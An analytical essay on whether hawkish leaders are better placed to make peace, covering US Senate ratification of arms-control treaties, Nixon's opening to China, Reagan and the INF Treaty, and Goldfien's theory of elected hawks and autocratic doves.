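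Even 0.14 is too low, since some of the agreements came in pairs. Nixon submitted the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement as a package, and the Senate approved the two treaties on underground explosions together in 1990. If each pair counts once, the probability is about 0.19. Grouping the agreements by the president in office at the vote, rather than at the signing, moves the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Republicans and START II to the Democrats. The totals remain nine out of nine for Republicans and four out of six for Democrats.

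Republican presidents eventually won Senate consent for all nine of their agreements, but two took 14 years. The Ford administration submitted the two treaties on underground explosions in 1976, and senators doubted that the United States could measure the size of Soviet tests from seismic readings alone. According to Woolf, the Senate called for talks on closer monitoring instead of voting. It consented in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on new verification protocols. If we count these treaties as failures at the first attempt, Republicans succeeded with seven of nine agreements and Democrats with four of six, which is almost no difference.

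The votes by party are more informative than the overall approval rate. Democratic support never fell below 83 percent for any treaty that reached a vote. At least 88 percent of Republicans voted for each treaty signed by a Republican president. Their support for treaties signed by Democratic presidents was 76, 100 and 80 percent in the 1960s, then 7 percent in 1999 and 33 percent in 2010. Republicans may have become less willing to trust Democrats on defence over those decades, or less willing to let them win, but the votes alone don't show which.

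START II is close to a case in which the treaty stays the same and the president changes. Bush signed it on 3 January 1993, and the Senate approved it by a wide margin under Clinton. This fits the model, in which senators are reassured by which president chose to sign. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is not on Kreps and colleagues' list, met more resistance, so a Republican signature evidently didn't satisfy everyone. The United States signed it in the same month, just before Bush left office. Its supporters postponed a vote in September 1996 because they weren't sure of winning, and when the Senate approved it 74–26 in April 1997, it attached nearly 30 conditions.

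### SALT I and SALT II

Because the overall record is so inconclusive, Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties in detail. The first pair came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1972 Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each side only two missile defence sites, and the Interim Agreement, which restricted the building of new missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union kept more missiles, while the United States kept its lead in technology, including missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

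Democrats held 55 Senate seats and had been fighting Nixon over Vietnam, but by January 1972 the White House was hearing that no more than 20 senators would vote against the arms agreements. Nixon concentrated on the hawks, telling Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, to approach individual senators and opinion makers on the right and stress that the military supported the agreements. Haig expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but remarked that "they have nowhere else to go". If conservatives dislike an agreement but have no other leader to turn to, their objections do little damage, so a hawk can have an advantage even without being more credible.

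Nixon did make concessions to win support for SALT I. *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) describes how Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) made a broad programme of new strategic weapons a fairly explicit condition of their backing. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, and to increase other parts of the defence budget. Kreps and colleagues don't count this as much of a concession, because Nixon wanted these weapons anyway. Kissinger later said the same, but he had an interest in denying that the administration had given anything away. The better evidence is that Nixon had asked for extra Trident money in the 1973 budget before the agreements were complete.

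A side payment is a concession only if the president would rather not make it. Funding a submarine to win Senate votes can be a concession for a dovish president, while a hawkish one may have wanted the submarine anyway. This definition makes sense, but it means that nobody can calculate the premium a president paid for ratification from a budget alone, without knowing what the president would have spent if there were no treaty.

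Presidents can also make ratification easier by asking for less in negotiations. Miller reports that Nixon and Kissinger didn't pursue a ban on multiple warheads in SALT I, partly because Laird and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed one and winning them over seemed to require too many concessions. (Kissinger blamed the Soviets for the lack of serious discussion.) Nixon therefore won ratification easily partly because the agreement left out a limit that the military would have fought.

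Nixon also lost some of the hawks' trust, which later presidents would need. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, accepted the unequal missile numbers in return for an amendment demanding equality in any later treaty, which the White House supported. *Sold Out* (Cameron, 2016) finds that Nixon and Kissinger had kept promising hawks that the talks would bring results, and eventually decided they could live with the hostility of what Nixon called "the nut right". When it emerged how little the Soviets had conceded, Nixon and Kissinger's former allies felt betrayed, and Cameron argues that this shortened détente.

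President Carter had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and had cancelled the B-1 bomber, which his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, described as politically damaging. In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that he needed the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators for SALT II. He signed the treaty in June 1979.

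Carter struggled at first to find an endorser for the treaty. To please Senator Jackson, the administration had let his protégé, General Edward Rowny, join the delegation, but Rowny resigned just before the signing and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to run for president. White House staff thought he might support the treaty if he could make the administration pay a "huge and well-publicized price", but Baker came out against it on 27 June.

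Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose colleagues followed his lead on military questions, said he would support SALT II in return for a larger defence budget. Carter had asked for a 3 percent rise, but on 2 August Nunn and two colleagues demanded a real increase of 4 to 5 percent. Carter resisted publicly because he feared inflation and the reaction on the left, where three senators had already warned him that adding other weapons would violate the spirit of the treaty. He conceded part of the increase in October and announced a rise of around 4 percent on 12 December.

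Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to complain that American military power was still slipping. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of the month, and Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration. In the model's terms, senators now thought the world was probably unsafe, and nothing Carter could offer would have changed their minds.

Kreps and colleagues see SALT II as a near success, and quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who judged that the Senate would have approved it in the second half of August. But Woolf thinks support was probably too weak even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Miller recalls that senators sympathetic to the treaty were glad to avoid a vote once they saw how strongly the public opposed it. Nunn never endorsed it. The case is good evidence that a dovish president has to make more concessions to get a treaty ratified, but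 much weaker evidence that a dove can win ratification by making them.

The treaty still had some effect. Reagan had opposed it, but Woolf notes that he pledged not to deploy forces that would undercut its central limits, and this remained his policy until 1985, when the treaty would have expired.

### SORT and New START

George W. Bush saw no need for a treaty to reduce US nuclear forces and planned to make the cuts without one. He accepted a formal document only because Russia insisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of treaties, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). The two sides negotiated the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) in five months. It limited each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads within a decade, but it had no inspection system of its own and didn't require either side to destroy any weapons.

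Senator John Kerry called George W. Bush's 2002 Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His amendments to strengthen verification failed 50–45, and his fellow Democrat Joe Biden supported the treaty as it stood. Doves preferred a weak treaty to none, and the Joint Chiefs and leading Republicans were satisfied. No senator voted against it, and Bush conceded almost nothing to get it ratified.

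Obama's New START lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads and added new inspections. His administration expected the treaty to pass easily, but Democrats held 57 seats and needed at least nine Republican votes. Most Republicans looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, a long-standing critic of arms control, for guidance. Officials contacted Kyl at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010.

When Obama submitted the New START treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. After Republicans made large gains in that autumn's elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. Republican senator Jon Kyl withdrew his support that November. Obama kept the funding offer open and won the support of Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee, while former secretaries of state who had served five Republican presidents published an article in favour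 of the treaty. In December, a few days before the vote, Obama also wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not restrict missile defence. The treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and received 71.

The premium is only the part of the $85 billion beyond what Obama would have spent without a treaty to sell, and nobody has established that figure. He agreed that the arsenal needed modernising, although he said these sums were more than he would have preferred. The money was also promised over ten years of budgets, most of which later presidents and Congresses would write. In the model, the treaty and the payment either both take effect or neither does, but a real endorser has to trust future governments to keep paying.

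Side payments for ratification offset part of the arms reduction, so supporters of disarmament may reasonably ask what they gained. Kreps and colleagues suggest that a dovish president who makes large enough payments could end up with a higher total military effort than a more moderate president would have chosen. Voters notice the treaty more than the payments, so the president keeps a dovish reputation and the next Democrat faces the same doubts.

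### The two test bans

The 1963 and 1999 votes on nuclear testing, which fall outside the paired comparison, show two other outcomes for Democratic presidents. Kennedy wanted to ban all tests. According to Miller, Kennedy settled for a treaty that allowed underground testing because he couldn't persuade the Joint Chiefs to back a broader ban and believed the Senate wouldn't approve a treaty without their support.

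Even then the Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better means of detecting Soviet tests. Kennedy accepted them. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the treaty might increase American nuclear superiority because the United States was better at underground testing (Cameron's *What History Can Teach* recounts the argument). Jackson endorsed the treaty, and the Senate approved it 80–19.

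The bargain looks very much like the one in the model that Kreps and colleagues published 55 years later. But Kennedy is an awkward example of a dove. He had campaigned on the claim that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, and after the Cuban missile crisis he credited American military superiority with forcing them to back down. If a president with this record still had to make concessions to win ratification, a dovish reputation can't be the only reason Democrats have to concede more.

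Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The Arms Control Association reported that Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the committee had voted on two unrelated sets of agreements. In October 1999, 48 senators voted in favour, 51 voted against and one answered "present", leaving the treaty 19 votes short of two-thirds. Richard Lugar and John Warner, two Republicans with long experience of defence and foreign policy who would later support SORT, voted no, according to the roll call reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

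If the informed Republicans in the Senate vote no, a dove's treaty has no hawkish endorser, and in the model the Senate should reject it. The defeat doesn't show whether Clinton could have changed the result by offering more. Senators might have refused whatever he offered because they doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests, or because they didn't want to hand him a victory. By Woolf's count, this was the only time in the 60 years before 2015 that the Senate voted down a treaty limiting American weapons or military activities. Opponents have more often stopped a treaty by preventing a vote.

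### Are the paired treaties comparable?

The two pairs don't isolate the effect of the president, because other conditions differed too. SALT II covered more than SALT I and followed several years of Soviet activity in Africa and Asia that made Americans doubt Moscow's intentions. New START came after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and went before a more partisan Senate. A hawkish president might also have struggled to get either treaty ratified.

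Kreps and colleagues concede that a perfectly controlled comparison is impossible, but they point out that both SALT agreements date from the Cold War and both later treaties from after it, and that the treaties in each pair limited the same kind of weapon. They also note that Ford left Carter a nearly finished SALT II, which they see as evidence against the idea that any second SALT treaty was bound to run into trouble.

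While fighting Reagan for the Republican nomination in 1976, Ford stopped using the word "détente" and put SALT II on hold, a decision he later regretted, according to Miller. He judged the agreement too politically risky to sign in an election year. Conservatives regarded Ford as soft, so a firmer hawk might have gone ahead, but his hesitation suggests that the political climate for arms limits had worsened before Carter took office.

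SALT I may also have passed easily because it had broad appeal. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer distinguishes people who want disarmament, people who want a stable nuclear balance and people who want an advantage over the rival, and argues that the ABM Treaty gave all of them something. Such an agreement might have passed under a Democrat too.

The second comparison is more persuasive. SORT had weaker verification and, by some counts, made deeper cuts, because under New START a bomber counts as one warhead however many it carries. If senators had judged the treaties by their terms, those worried about Russian cheating should have objected more to SORT. Instead they objected to New START, and some said the president was the reason. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that someone who believed in a world without nuclear weapons would not be an effective negotiator.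 Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia in Obama's White House, told Kreps that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they didn't trust Obama to have made the best deal.

McFaul was defending his side over its difficulties and Sessions was attacking an opponent, so neither is neutral. Republicans also had an election to win in November 2010. Kreps and colleagues accept that they can't separate distrust from partisanship here. Their evidence supports the claim that recent Democratic presidents have conceded more than Republicans for similar treaties, but gives weaker support to the claim that they did so because they were doves.

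### Who ended the agreements

George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002. Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing a Russian violation (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2020), and in 2020 he left the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed observation flights over members' territory. None of the three withdrawals went to the Senate for approval. Nixon had won 88 Senate votes for the ABM Treaty and Reagan 93 for the INF Treaty. Both treaties lasted about 30 years, but Republican signatures and large Senate majorities did not stop later Republican presidents from withdrawing.

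New START's end was less clear-cut. In 2020 Trump declined the full five-year extension that the treaty allowed and sought a shorter one, but the talks failed. Biden agreed to the five years almost as soon as he took office, and the extension took effect on 3 February 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, including the verification provisions. The treaty expired in February 2026, during Trump's second term, and its terms did not allow another extension. Trump did not withdraw from it, but he had no replacement ready.

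Democratic presidents have let limits lapse as well. The SALT I Interim Agreement expired in 1977 under Carter, with nothing legally binding to replace it. Washington also wasn't always the first to abandon its commitments. The Obama administration had accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty before the United States withdrew from it. But every American withdrawal from these agreements has come under a Republican president. A rival deciding what a treaty is worth has to weigh those withdrawals against the Republicans' easier time in the Senate, because a hawkish president may win ratification of a treaty that a later hawkish president abandons.

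## Case histories: Nixon in China, Reagan and the INF Treaty, and the counterexamples

Transcripts, polls and diplomatic papers are better evidence than Senate votes of whether people at home accepted a deal because a hawk had made it, and whether the rival would have dealt with a dove. Votes reveal little about motives, and the Senate never voted on Nixon's trip to China.

### Nixon's opening and the public

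Nixon moved slowly at first. In March 1969 he rejected a State Department recommendation to lift the restrictions on private travel to China, although the Wilson Center notes that Johnson's officials had already been approving trips by virtually anyone except tourists. Documents from the National Security Archive show that later that year he and Kissinger tried to contact Beijing secretly through Pakistan and Romania while limiting the State Department's role. Kissinger flew to Beijing in secret in July 1971, and on 15 July Nixon announced on television that he would also visit China.

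Nixon's secrecy makes it harder to tell whether his reputation protected him, because opponents learned of the opening to China too late to stop it. A dove could have used secrecy in the same way, as Carter later did.

Nixon expected voters to dislike an opening to China. Dube's annotated chronology of Nixon's trip includes a conversation from 14 April 1971 in which he told his aide Charles Colson that "people are against Communist China period". Colson replied that the policy wouldn't help with middle America but might appeal to the young. The next day Nixon told Kissinger that the hawks trusted him.

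Nixon had misjudged the public. In a Harris poll that May, 70 percent of Americans wanted friendlier relations with Communist China, and in July two-thirds called the planned trip a good thing. Kafura concludes from these polls, in *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today*, that Nixon was following a public that already favored an opening to China. Americans also supported arms control with China, with 76 percent wanting an agreement on nuclear weapons, though only 22 percent expected the trip to produce one.

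In the formal models, a hawk's advantage depends on voters doubting that cooperation is safe. If 70 percent already wanted better relations, a dove might have had little trouble persuading them. The polls don't quite prove this, since people answered while Nixon was president, and some may have felt comfortable with friendlier relations because he would be handling them. Respondents were also divided over whether relations with Beijing should take priority over relations with Taiwan, with 26 percent choosing Beijing, 25 percent choosing Taiwan, and 29 percent considering the two equally important.

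The trip had little effect on Nixon's popularity. According to Gallup, his approval rating was 49 percent in January 1972, 53 percent just before he left and 56 percent when he returned. The three-point rise over the trip is about the size of an ordinary sampling error.

### The conservative revolt

Conservatives reacted more angrily than the public did. Twelve editors and activists, led by William F. Buckley of *National Review*, publicly suspended their support for Nixon. Time's *The Right Wing v. Nixon* reported that many on the right already resented his welfare reform, defence cuts and deficit spending, and that China was "the final straw". Reagan, then governor of California, was furious when the United Nations expelled Taiwan in October 1971 and urged Nixon to stop taking part in UN votes, but Nixon ignored the advice.

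In December the twelve recruited John Ashbrook, an Ohio congressman, to challenge Nixon from the right for the Republican nomination, according to Time's *A Small Paul Revere*. Ashbrook won 9.7 percent in the New Hampshire primary and 9.8 percent in California, his best result. Pete McCloskey, a liberal Republican also running against Nixon, won 19.8 percent in New Hampshire, about twice Ashbrook's share. Ashbrook endorsed Nixon in August.

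Even so, Nixon made concessions to contain the revolt. The American Conservative's *When Conservatives Tried to Throw Out Richard Nixon* describes how Vice President Spiro Agnew told Buckley that a substantially larger defence budget was coming. Nixon also promised to keep Agnew, a favourite of the right, on the ticket, and he vetoed a childcare bill that conservatives hated. The magazine admires Ashbrook and may give him too much credit, because Nixon could have had other reasons for each decision. But the episode suggests that hawks also make concessions when they depart from hawkish policy. Nixon's concessions protected his renomination, whereas Carter and Obama had to make theirs to get the agreement itself approved.

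Trust in Nixon's judgement and party loyalty could each explain why the revolt stayed so small. The Ripon Society (1972) quoted a Republican who defended the China trip as a decision by "the man with access to all the facts". This closely matches the models' assumption that leaders know more than voters. But the same Republican used the same argument to defend Nixon's economic controls and deficits, where an anti-communist record was no reason to trust him. He may simply have been loyal to a president of his own party.

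The other explanation is that conservatives had no better candidate. Senator Bob Dole predicted on 30 July 1971 that the dissenters would support Nixon in the end (Robert J. Dole Archive and Special Collections, 1971). Time magazine expected them to do little more than withhold money and volunteers. Their alternative in the November 1972 election was George McGovern, who was well to Nixon's left. Conservatives' lack of an alternative would help any Republican president, including one not regarded as a hawk.

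Nixon's case is therefore some evidence for the modest claim that hawks lose less support at home when they make deals with a rival, but much weaker evidence for the usual explanation, that a hawk's word convinces doubters.

### Would Beijing have received a Democrat?

The claim that only a hawk could have gone to China also depends on whether Beijing was willing to talk. Johnson, a Democrat, had tentatively signalled an interest in talks before Nixon took office, as *Piercing the bamboo curtain* (Lumbers, 2005) describes in detail. Beijing ignored the signals while the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Communist Party, was at its most radical.

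The Soviet threat then changed China's calculations. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, and Mao asked four marshals to reassess China's position. In September they reported that Moscow wanted a war with China but was afraid to start one, largely because it didn't know how Washington would react (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 1969, *Our Views about the Current Situation*). They added that the Soviets feared an alignment between China and the United States, and recommended responding positively to the American offer of talks "when the timing is proper". This reasoning doesn't depend on Nixon being a hawk, since the same offer from a President Humphrey would have been just as useful against Moscow.

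The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* says that the escalating conflict with Moscow does not completely explain Beijing's turn to Washington, and notes that Mao ordered the publication of Nixon's conciliatory inaugural address in January 1969, before the fighting. But the Soviet threat explains better than Nixon's reputation why Beijing rebuffed Johnson and received Nixon. The threat raised one of the three chances in the product, the chance that the rival would accept, and would probably have done so for any president.

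Beijing was also willing to receive Democrats. In April 1971, before inviting Nixon, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, invited Senator Mansfield through the exiled Cambodian prince Norodom Sihanouk. After Nixon received his invitation, he had Mansfield's trip postponed until April 1972, two months after his own. The Wilson Center asks why Humphrey couldn't have gone if Mansfield could. One answer is that a president's visit, unlike a senator's, commits the country to a change in policy and gives the opposition something to attack. Mansfield's comfortable re-election in 1970 shows that Montana tolerated his views on China, but not that the whole country would have tolerated a Democratic president acting on them.

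The National Interest's *What If Nixon Never Went to China?* (2019) imagines Humphrey winning in 1968. It argues that Republicans would have attacked him mercilessly for an opening to Beijing, particularly if he was also winding down the war in Vietnam, and that he might have waited until after the 1972 election. That would have delayed the opening by a few years. Nobody can test this, but it is a plausible estimate of the political difficulty a dove would have faced. It fits the claim that an opening was harder for a dove far better than the claim that only Nixon could go.

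Mao's remark about rightists is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldfien quotes him as saying both that he preferred rightists and that those on the right can do what those on the left talk about. But in the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972), only the first statement, "I like rightists", is Mao's. Nixon offered the second as an explanation. Kissinger then offered a different one, that the American left was pro-Soviet and would not encourage a move towards Beijing, and Mao replied to Kissinger, "Exactly that."

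Mao was also being charming to a guest. He joked that he had voted for Nixon, and he said that China could not avoid dealing with the Democrats if they returned to office and that Eisenhower's Republican administration hadn't thought things out either. The conversation shows that Mao was happy to deal with a right-winger, but not that he would have turned away a Democrat or that he valued Nixon for his ability to sell the opening at home.

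### Reagan, Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

Reagan reached no arms agreement with Moscow in his first four years in office. Three ageing Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, when Gorbachev took over. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Reagan was known as a hawk throughout, so his reputation can't by itself explain why an agreement came when it did.

Reagan had changed somewhat as well. He softened his tone towards Moscow in a speech in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. *Trends and Patterns in Americans' Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union* (1989) found that public hostility to the Soviet Union rose until 1982–83 and then declined until 1988. The decline therefore began before Gorbachev took office, though he did a great deal to speed it up.

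The right fought the INF Treaty harder than it had fought the opening to China. *National Review* called the emerging deal a suicide pact, and Howard Phillips, head of the Conservative Caucus, a lobby, described Reagan as a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. Newspaper advertisements compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, who appeased Hitler. In April 1987, Nixon and Kissinger warned in a joint article that the wrong deal could cause a crisis in NATO. Of the leading candidates for the next Republican nomination, only Vice President Bush supported the treaty from the start.

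None of this made much difference in the Senate, which approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, with four Republicans and one Democrat opposed. The treaty needed 66 votes and received 51 from Democrats and 42 from the 46 Republicans. If a Democratic president had submitted the same text and kept the same Democrats, he would have needed 15 Republicans, or about a third of them. That is almost exactly the proportion that supported New START in 2010. The INF Treaty might therefore have faced a close vote under a Democrat, although Republicans in 1988 were less uniformly hostile to Democratic presidents than those of 2010.

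### The politics of opposites

Polls on the Soviet Union suggest another reason a hawk's change of course might be popular. Nincic (1988), in *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Politics of Opposites*, argues that the public usually wants both toughness and conciliation, and worries most about whichever it thinks the government is neglecting. It therefore wants conciliation from an administration it regards as hawkish and toughness from one it regards as dovish.

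Polling under Carter and Reagan broadly followed this pattern. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of the polls, reports that the public tended to find Carter too soft and was at first much more satisfied with Reagan's harder line. Goldfien, citing Nincic, adds that approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's surged when he began to engage with Moscow more vigorously.

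In the formal models, voters learn from a hawk's proposal that cooperation is safe, whereas in Nincic's politics of opposites they may learn nothing about safety and simply feel that there has been enough confrontation. The hawk benefits from meeting a demand that his own earlier policy created. A dove who turned tough would benefit in the same way.

The two explanations also imply different durations of support. If voters trusted Reagan's judgement, they should have kept supporting cooperation until they learned something new about the Soviet Union. If they only wanted a correction, their support for further concessions should have faded as his policy became more conciliatory. A hawk relying on the politics of opposites might therefore benefit from concluding an agreement quickly.

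Neither explanation accounts for everything in the polls, because Soviet behaviour changed too. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan while Carter was president, and Gorbachev offered arms cuts while Reagan was. Voters who cared only about Soviet behaviour could also have disliked Carter's cooperation and liked Reagan's.

### Reagan's standing or Gorbachev's concessions?

Melvyn Leffler, a Cold War historian whom Goldfien quotes, thinks that Reagan's reputation for toughness gave him a flexibility that other American politicians lacked. He also argues that it encouraged Gorbachev, who knew that an agreement with Reagan would last. Gorbachev agreed in a 2004 article written after Reagan's death, in which he said Reagan's most important attribute was the trust of the American people. A tribute is weak evidence of what Gorbachev really thought, but the claim is specific, and he could have praised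 something else.

Still, almost any president could easily have defended the text of the treaty. In November 1981 Reagan had proposed that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles in Europe, an offer many critics assumed he meant Moscow to refuse. Gorbachev eventually agreed to this and more. He dropped the demand to count British and French nuclear forces, stopped insisting that the United States first restrict its missile defence programme, and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States 846.

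Gorbachev also made himself popular in the United States. When he came to Washington to sign the treaty, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60 percent considered him different from earlier Soviet leaders. His popularity reduced the distrust that gives a hawk an advantage at home. In the worked example of the credibility gap, a dove could sell a deal once voters thought it had a roughly even chance of being safe, and Gorbachev's concessions may have convinced many Americans that the chance was better than that.

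Reagan's standing probably explains why the Senate majority was so large and the revolt on the right so weak. Gorbachev's concessions explain most of the rest of the outcome, including why there was a treaty to vote on. The case supports the claim that hawks lose less support at home when they agree to arms limits. It offers little support for the claim that they reach more agreements, because Reagan, in office since 1981, reached no arms limitation agreement with the Soviets until he had a dove to negotiate with.

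### Goldfien: hawks where voters matter, doves where they don't

Goldfien's theory tries to explain why, if hawks make the best peacemakers, a dove in Moscow did so much to end the Cold War. He argues that the value of a hawk's credibility depends on electoral accountability, the degree to which voters can remove a leader for a policy they dislike. An accountable leader has to convince voters that a rapprochement is wise, which favours hawks, while a leader they can't remove needs only to want one, which favours doves.

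The theory also implies that a foreign government would rather negotiate with an elected hawk, who can win domestic support for an agreement, than with an elected dove, who may not be able to. When it faces an autocrat, it has less reason to worry about domestic support, so it prefers a dove who will reciprocate. The most promising combination is therefore an elected hawk and a dovish autocrat.

Goldfien argues that dictators should gain no special credibility from being hawks, even if they answer to a politburo or a group of generals. The hawk's advantage comes from knowing more than the people who must approve the deal. Regime insiders tend to be experienced in foreign affairs and often supply the dictator's information, so they learn little from a hawk's proposal.

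Goldfien classifies regimes using the dataset *Democracy and Dictatorship Revisited*, which counts a country as democratic if competitive elections choose its leaders. He classifies leaders as hawks or doves by their earlier beliefs. Gorbachev counts as a dove because he considered the invasion of Afghanistan a mistake from the outset and called for eliminating nuclear weapons on a visit to Britain in 1984, before he led the Soviet Union. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister from 1977, counts as a hawk. *Time* called him a "superhawk" when he was elected, and a CIA analysis traced his hard line to his years leading the Irgun, a paramilitary group.

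Goldfien then compares two rapprochements that had the same combination of leaders but differed in most other ways.

| | United States and Soviet Union | Israel and Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Elected hawk | Reagan | Begin |
| Unelected dove | Gorbachev | Sadat |
| Constraints on the unelected leader | Party elite | Few |
| Major territorial dispute | No | Yes, over Sinai |
| Neighbouring countries | No | Yes |
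| Balance of power | Becoming less equal | Becoming more equal |

This is a least-similar design, so if the leaders' types seem to have mattered in the same way in both cases, differences between the cases, such as geography, are unlikely to explain the result.

### Begin and Sadat

Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970 and told an American envoy at his predecessor's funeral that he would go to any lengths for peace. A few months later he surprised two American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord with Israel. He attacked Israel in October 1973 but sought a settlement both before and after the war. In September 1977 he sent a confidant to meet secretly with the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, in Morocco, and in November he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament.

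Begin was a difficult negotiator, but he agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Just before parliament voted on the Camp David accords in 1978, 75 percent of Israelis supported them. Goldfien cites the Israeli political scientist Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, who found that the public thought the concessions were reasonable because people assumed Begin would have accepted them only if there was no alternative. This finding is the best direct evidence in either case for the mechanism in the formal models, since it describes people judging the deal by what they knew of the hawk's beliefs.

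Sadat cared much less about opinion at home. Police broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem, and he kept negotiating even as several foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned. Gorbachev was similarly free to choose the people around him. He replaced Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving foreign minister, with Eduard Shevardnadze. His adviser Anatoly Dobrynin recalled that Gorbachev felt no need to explain the full direction of his foreign policy to the public.

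### What each side saw in the other

Some of Goldfien's evidence concerns whether negotiators preferred the types of counterpart his theory predicts. Kissinger reported that Sadat believed a strong Israeli leader, not an affable one, would make peace. In 1975, two years before Begin's election, Sadat complained to the American ambassador that Israel had nobody who could guide the public. Nixon made the same argument to Gorbachev in July 1986, urging him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for someone more dovish.

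Reagan concluded after his first meeting with Gorbachev that the Soviet leader was less rigid than his predecessors. When Gorbachev wrote to propose deep nuclear cuts, Reagan noted in his diary that turning them down would be hard to explain. Reagan's officials worried little about whether Gorbachev could deliver on his proposals. Jack Matlock, the White House specialist on the Soviet Union, described Gromyko's removal as a brilliant move that put Gorbachev directly in charge of foreign policy. Begin and his colleagues were likewise convinced after the Jerusalem visit that Sadat was sincere.

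Moscow's preferences had been less clear in 1968, when two well-informed Soviet officials disagreed about whether a hawk or a dove would make the better partner. According to the National Archives, Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer, hoped Nixon would win that year's election because nobody could accuse Nixon of being soft on communism. Goldfien's theory would have predicted this preference. But Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, favoured Humphrey, whom he thought unlikely ever to start a world war.

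Sadat, too, sought an agreement before a hawk was in power. He had been trying since 1971, when the more dovish Labour Party governed Israel, though Begin's hawkish reputation may later have raised his hopes.

### What two successes can establish

Both cases ended in rapprochement and had the same combination of leaders, so Goldfien can't show that a different combination would have done worse. He acknowledges that the design does not track how a change in leaders changes the outcome. Suppose 50 pairings of an elected hawk with an unelected dove produced 5 rapprochements, while 50 pairings of two doves produced 10. Someone who studied two of the first 5 would find the hawk reassuring voters and the dove pressing ahead, as Goldfien does, even though pairs of doves succeeded twice as often.

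Goldfien tries to compensate by looking for what participants thought would have happened under a different leader, as in Gorbachev's tribute to Reagan. This helps, but people who have just made peace with each other have reasons to call each other indispensable. Goldfien himself recommends counting how often hawks and doves pursue and achieve rapprochement across all rivalries.

Sadat's label is also open to dispute. Goldfien calls him a dove, but the Wilson Center lists him with Begin among notorious hardliners, and Cukierman and Tommasi use him as an example of a hawk who made peace, so he serves as evidence for two different theories. Goldfien's case rests partly on an American diplomat's recollections of Sadat in a 1990 interview, long after the outcome was known. The remark at the funeral is better evidence because it was made at the time, but those who consider Sadat a hawk can likewise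 point to the 1973 war.

Making peace was dangerous for Sadat and Gorbachev even though neither dove answered to voters. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in October 1981, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, partly because of his concessions. Goldfien is probably right that neither man worried much about public opinion, but the theory largely leaves out another reason for an autocratic dove to be cautious, which is the fear of being killed or deposed.

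The opening to China also fits the theory awkwardly. Goldfien doesn't classify Mao, but a leader who had sent troops to fight the Americans in Korea and called for the defeat of imperialism was hardly a dove in 1969. If he was a hawk, the event that gave the saying its name brought together two hawks, one of them an autocrat, and under the theory autocratic hawks are unpromising peacemakers. Goldfien's theory is probabilistic, so it can survive an exception, but this one suggests that a common enemy can matter more than either leader's type.

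Jordan is another partial exception. Goldfien argues that Israel made peace with Jordan in the 1990s, but not with Syria, because King Hussein was dovish and Hafez al-Assad was hawkish. But Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister who signed the treaty with Hussein, belonged to Labour, the more dovish of Israel's two main parties. Although Rabin was a former general, the comparison supports the theory's claim about autocratic doves more than its claim about elected hawks.

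### Carter finishes what Nixon began

The plainest counterexample comes from China itself. Carter and Deng Xiaoping, rather than Nixon and Mao, established full diplomatic relations in January 1979, as the Association for Asian Studies' *The Nixon-Mao Summit* points out. Carter also withdrew recognition from Taiwan and gave notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with the island, the step conservatives had most feared. Ford, whom Reagan challenged from the right in 1976, had not done this.

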